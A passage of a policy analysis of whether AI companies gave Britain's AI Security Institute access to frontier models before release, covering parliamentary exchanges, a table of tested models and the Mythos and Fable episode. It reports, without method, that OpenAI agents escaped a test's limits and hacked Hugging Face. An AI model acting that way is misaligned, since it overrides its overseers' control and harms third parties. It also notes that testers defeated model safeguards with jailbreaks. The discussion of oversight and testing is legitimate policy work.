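By early December 2026, the government seems not to have introduced a bill to compel access to frontier models. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new Labour government, wrote to a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though not to rely on law alone (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative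 framework for frontier AI and listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps.

On 30 November, Burnham presented MPs with a letter from AISI. After three years of testing, the government's own experts there believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham proposed four principles for a global agreement, including independent verification of how developers manage risk. By Camrose's reasoning, the experts' uncertainty could justify delaying legislation further, but it is also what one would expect if they can be certain only after harm has occurred.

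### Camrose in opposition

Camrose became a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology after the election. He spoke in the November 2024 debate and, judging by Vallance's reply, raised the danger of companies moving their work offshore and the need for international standards. In July 2025 a viscount, probably Camrose, told the Lords that more than 150 European businesses had asked for a pause in the EU's AI Act, and asked whether Labour was still as keen to align with the EU as it had been in opposition.

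On 26 January 2026 Camrose said that regulation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "going to have to be global", because developers could do the research anywhere (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate*). He asked whether Britain was making full use of its ability to bring countries together. This is consistent with his remarks on deepfakes in 2023, but it raises a different obstacle to legislation. In office he had wanted Parliament to wait for evidence, which AISI could help to supply. A global agreement would depend on other governments, including those of the United States and China.

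## Whether the companies gave access

AISI tested some frontier models before their release, both while Camrose was a minister and afterwards. It is unclear whether every company on the Bletchley list gave it a model to test before release, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly withheld new models from it. Access is also of limited use if it comes too late or is too shallow, and AISI cannot delay a release, whatever it finds.

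### Up to July 2024

By early February 2024, three months after the summit, AISI was testing models before deployment, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). AISI chose models based on how accessible it expected them to be and how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, which it estimated partly from the computing power used to train them.

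Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, gave a little more detail in the institute's progress report in May. He said AISI had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", but did not name the model or its developer, or say how long the testers had or what they found. He also reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing, which could mean anything from completed tests to negotiations. He described the Bletchley deal more mildly than Camrose had, as an agreement to "collaborate on safety evaluations".

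The results AISI published that month came from five models that the public could already use, so it did not need early access to test them. In April it had tested their abilities in cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomous action, and had tried to get round their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat those safeguards, worked.

The clearest case from Camrose's time as minister came two weeks before he left. When Anthropic, one of the companies on the Bletchley list, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, it announced that it had given AISI the model for testing before deployment, as ministers said the companies had agreed to do. This single case does not show whether Camrose's claim about all the largest labs was true.

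### The committee's request for names

A month earlier, in April, Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had asked the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, which models AISI had seen. She declined to say, but told him that "where risks are found, we expect relevant action to be taken", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). She gave no example of a developer taking such action.

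In its report of 28 May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by "suggestions" that AISI had been unable to get unreleased models for testing. It said that this, if true, would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them, what it had found, and whether developers had made changes as a result or declined to. It also asked for a list of the models AISI could not get, with the reasons, and the names of any developers that had refused access.

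These requests cover most of what is needed to judge a promise of access. The main thing the committee did not ask was how long before release AISI had received each model.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. Its press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "reported" and quoted Clark as saying that developers had agreed to submit new models to AISI. The report's wording was safer because the Bletchley testing statement contains no such undertaking, as a developer accused of breaking its word could have pointed out.

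With an election coming, the committee addressed its recommendations to the next government. Camrose's government left office without formally replying. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* records that DSIT did not respond when the magazine asked whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide.

Labour replied on 10 January 2025 that AISI was working with multiple developers, but that the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*. Donelan had given the same reason nine months earlier. Nineteen months after Sunak announced the first promise of access, the government was still working on "securing access agreements" with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment, according to Wiggin's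 *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary.

Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to describe an unreleased model, but a much weaker reason not to name a company that refused access to a model now on sale, because the public already knows the model exists. The government could have answered that part of the committee's request without revealing how any model worked.

### The models on the public record

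By the time of Labour's reply, AISI and its American counterpart had published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). The institutes examined the models' capabilities in biology, cyber security, and software and AI development. They cautioned that their time and resources had been limited. They published each report after the model's release, too late to help customers decide whether to use the model on the first day.

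Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is the best-known case of late access. Time magazine reported in August 2025 that AISI had received the model only after its release. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. Both accounts can be true, because AISI could have tested the model after its release.

A peer had already raised a different problem with Gemini 2.5 in the Lords on 21 July 2025. According to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates, the peer said that companies had agreed at Bletchley Park not to release frontier models without a safety card explaining who had tested them and how, and that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without one. The Bletchley testing statement contains no such rule. The peer may have been thinking of the commitments that 16 developers made at the Seoul summit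 in May 2024, which included being appropriately transparent to outsiders about safety. According to the UK Parliament record, Lord Vallance, the minister, replied that AISI was "bringing their models in" and looking for vulnerabilities.

In October 2025 an MP asked the government to assess how mandatory pre-deployment testing would affect public risk. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, did not give an assessment. He said that AISI had tested "over 30 models from leading AI companies" since November 2023, before and after deployment (UK Parliament). He did not say how many of the models were unreleased when tested, so nearly all of them could already have been released.

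Another MP asked more narrowly in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as the MP said Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (UK Parliament).

Ministers were more open a few months later, on 20 May, when the government told the Commons that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model (Westminster Brief). Anthropic may have agreed to the disclosure. But if ministers name models only when AISI has had access, Parliament can't tell how often AISI has failed to get it.

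The table lists the models for which there is some public evidence either way.

| Model | Company | Release date | AISI access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier model | Not named | Not stated; tested by May 2024 | Yes | AI Security Institute |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic's announcement |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | Yes | Joint report with the US institute |
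| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | Yes | Joint report with the US institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | Reportedly not until after release | Time |
| Gemini 3 | Google | November 2025 | Yes, according to an MP's question; the government would not comment | UK Parliament |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Restricted to trusted organisations, June 2026 | Yes | UK Parliament |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Yes | UK Parliament |
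| New models of September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not stated | Reportedly withheld | Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* |

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Inflection and xAI were also on the Bletchley list, but early access to their models is not established. This is not evidence that they refused. Some may have given access confidentially, and others may have had no model that AISI wanted to test.

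### How much the testers could see

Much less is publicly known about how much access the companies gave than about whether they gave it. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had spoken to dozens of people working on AI evaluation or on safety in other industries, reported that access usually meant sending prompts to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Testers could not inspect the company's training data. They could see how a model responded to the prompts they thought of, but had trouble judging what else it might have learned.

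The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company could give AISI one version of a model, then change it before or after launch in ways that removed some of its safety features. AISI's findings would then apply to a version that nobody was using. This could happen without bad faith, since developers adjust their products all the time and small changes can have unpredictable effects.

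Some harms also come from products and how people use them. On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal. He did not say whether AISI had tested the version of Grok involved or had looked for that kind of misuse. Such misuse was not among the four areas on which AISI published results in 2024.

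By 2026 even a thorough test just before release could come too late. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute warned that risks were now emerging earlier, "during AI development itself". A Commons committee chair had written to Narayan about an example from that July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets (UK Parliament). The promises of 2023 were about testing models before public release, so they offered little protection against a model that could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

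Still, limited access has been useful. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute went too far in arguing that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can also keep a product off the market, as with medicines. A company can fix a flaw that testers report, and a government that knows what is coming can warn others. But the company can also choose to release the model unchanged.

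### Mythos and Fable

The Lords discussed that possibility on 16 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards that Anthropic had added for the public. The minister told peers that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release, and that this had helped to identify risks in advance (UK Parliament).

A peer then said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could expose dangerous information, "yet the model was released by Anthropic regardless". The peer asked whether the minister would now accept that voluntary cooperation was insufficient and give AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister did not dispute this account. She repeated that AISI had tested the models, and said it had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on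 protecting themselves. When another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak in Fable, she spoke of AISI's "great relationships with frontier developers".

AISI's findings do not by themselves show that Anthropic was reckless. Testers had got round the safeguards of all five public models in April 2024, so a rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak might have stopped every release. It matters how serious the weaknesses were and how much Anthropic fixed before launch, but the minister addressed neither point. It is also not established that AISI had found the flaw that soon caused trouble in Washington.

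The American government did have power over the models. It imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after Fable's release, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). The order barred non-US citizens from using them. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone, according to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (AI Safety Newsletter). The government lifted the restrictions on Fable at the end of June, after Anthropic had dealt with a cyber security jailbreak, and the model returned on 1 July.

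Britain had tested Fable before release but could not stop it, whereas the United States could withdraw it worldwide within days. Still, American compulsion was a poor example of regulation. It cut off users everywhere, and four members of Congress, from both parties, asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluations.

### Access withheld in September 2026

Three months later, on 25 September, Kelly reported that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Both companies had promised Sunak early or priority access in June 2023, and Anthropic had been the company most clearly on record as keeping that promise.

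It is not clear how far this was the companies' own choice. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that block was the reason, the companies' own government had stopped them from keeping to the voluntary arrangement, rather than the companies simply walking away from it, as Matt Clifford had warned in 2023 that they could.

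A British law requiring access would not have solved that problem. If the US government ordered a company to withhold a model and British law required the company to provide it, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain.

The reported reversal may have restored AISI's access, but AISI still depended on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November. In October, the day after Butcher's report, AISI said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to help the industry develop better technical practices.
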